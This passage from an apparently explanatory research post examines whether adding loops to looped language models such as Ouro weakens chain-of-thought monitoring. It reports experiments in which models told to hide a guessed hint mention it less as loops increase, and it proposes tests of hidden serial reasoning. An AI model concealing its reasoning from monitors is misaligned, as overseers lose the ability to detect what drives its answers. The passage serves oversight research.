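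The score accounts for how often the guess mattered. Suppose Ouro is right 20% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. Then at least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75%, are due to the guess. If the monitor detects this influence in 45% of the correct answers, the score is 45/75, or 60%. The score can't go above 100%.

Wang and colleagues ran both Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. Scores fell on three of the tasks with a guessed answer, and the table shows these results for the smaller model when the prompt told it to hide the guess:

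| Task | Score, 4 loops | Score, 8 loops | Correct answers, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54% → 49% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52% → 59% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64% → 57% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

On the other five tasks, the score for the written reasoning hardly changed. In one logic problem, the model with four loops explicitly worked towards the user's guess. With six loops, it used the guess only as a check, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

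This is the most direct evidence that loops can affect monitoring, since the weights stay the same and only the loop count changes. But it doesn't show that the model moved its reasoning steps out of the text. The smaller model wrote slightly more with eight loops. Across both models, all eight tasks and both stress tests, the change in score didn't correlate significantly with the change in text length or in the share of correct answers. The larger model did write 16% less on logic problems under the same instruction, and its share of correct answers rose from 71% to 79%, as one would expect if loops replaced some writing. On science and engineering, it wrote slightly more.

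A model that mentions the guess less often may be better at following the instruction to hide it, which is a different skill from doing many steps without writing them down. The results also come from a single model family running beyond the four loops it was trained with. The logic task has only 50 questions, and Wang and colleagues kept only those where the guess helped at all three loop counts. The results show that extra loops can make a model's reliance on a hint less visible, but not how much reasoning each loop does.

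Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When instructed to hide the hint, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 78.8% on average, while the other models scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. The models differ in training data and abilities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping, but it doesn't suggest that two loops make a model harder to monitor.

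At eight loops, the larger Ouro model runs 384 layers for every token and still generates about 3,500 tokens per answer. More depth doesn't automatically shorten a model's output. Ouro learned to write out its reasoning with four loops, and these tests didn't train it to use the additional ones.

### What a better estimate would report

A useful measurement would report how many loops a model needs at several problem lengths, because a single length can't show whether the model computes a fixed number of steps per loop or doubles the number of steps it has covered with each loop. A model that solves a 20-step problem in five loops would need ten loops for 40 steps at a fixed rate, but only six with doubling.

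The tasks should have a known serial depth, at least under standard conjectures, as chained products of five-card shuffles do. They should also keep all the information from earlier steps, so that a model can't answer from the end of the problem alone. If the loop count doesn't grow with length on such a task, the test probably has a shortcut its designers missed.

Developers should also state how many loops the model had in training for problems of each length, since Zhang and colleagues found that this loop budget largely determined the speed of their S4 networks. The block may be capable of much higher speeds than the one the network learned at a single budget. To find out, a developer could continue training with fewer loops until accuracy falls, as Zhang and colleagues did when they moved trained networks to a tighter budget.

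Answering Greenblatt's question about the dial would take a similar test in the other direction. The developer would run the model with two and four times its normal number of loops, before and after a little fine-tuning, and report the longest problem it solves each time. Sheffield and colleagues likewise suggest that it would be informative to know the greatest depth at which a model could readily perform well, in addition to the greatest depth it uses in practice.

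Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a model like Astra, because they can't read its internal states or change its loop count. But they can ask it to answer without writing out its steps, and compare its performance on two tasks that take the same number of steps when solved one step at a time. In the first task, every rule has a single condition ("if a then b"), so the steps combine easily. In the second, the rules have two conditions, and no compact way to combine them is known. If a model could follow 500 rules of the first kind but only 30 levels of the second, most of its apparent depth on the first task would come from shortcuts. If it did equally well on both, it would probably be working through the steps in sequence, and the number of steps divided by the number of loops would be a reasonable estimate of its average steps per loop.
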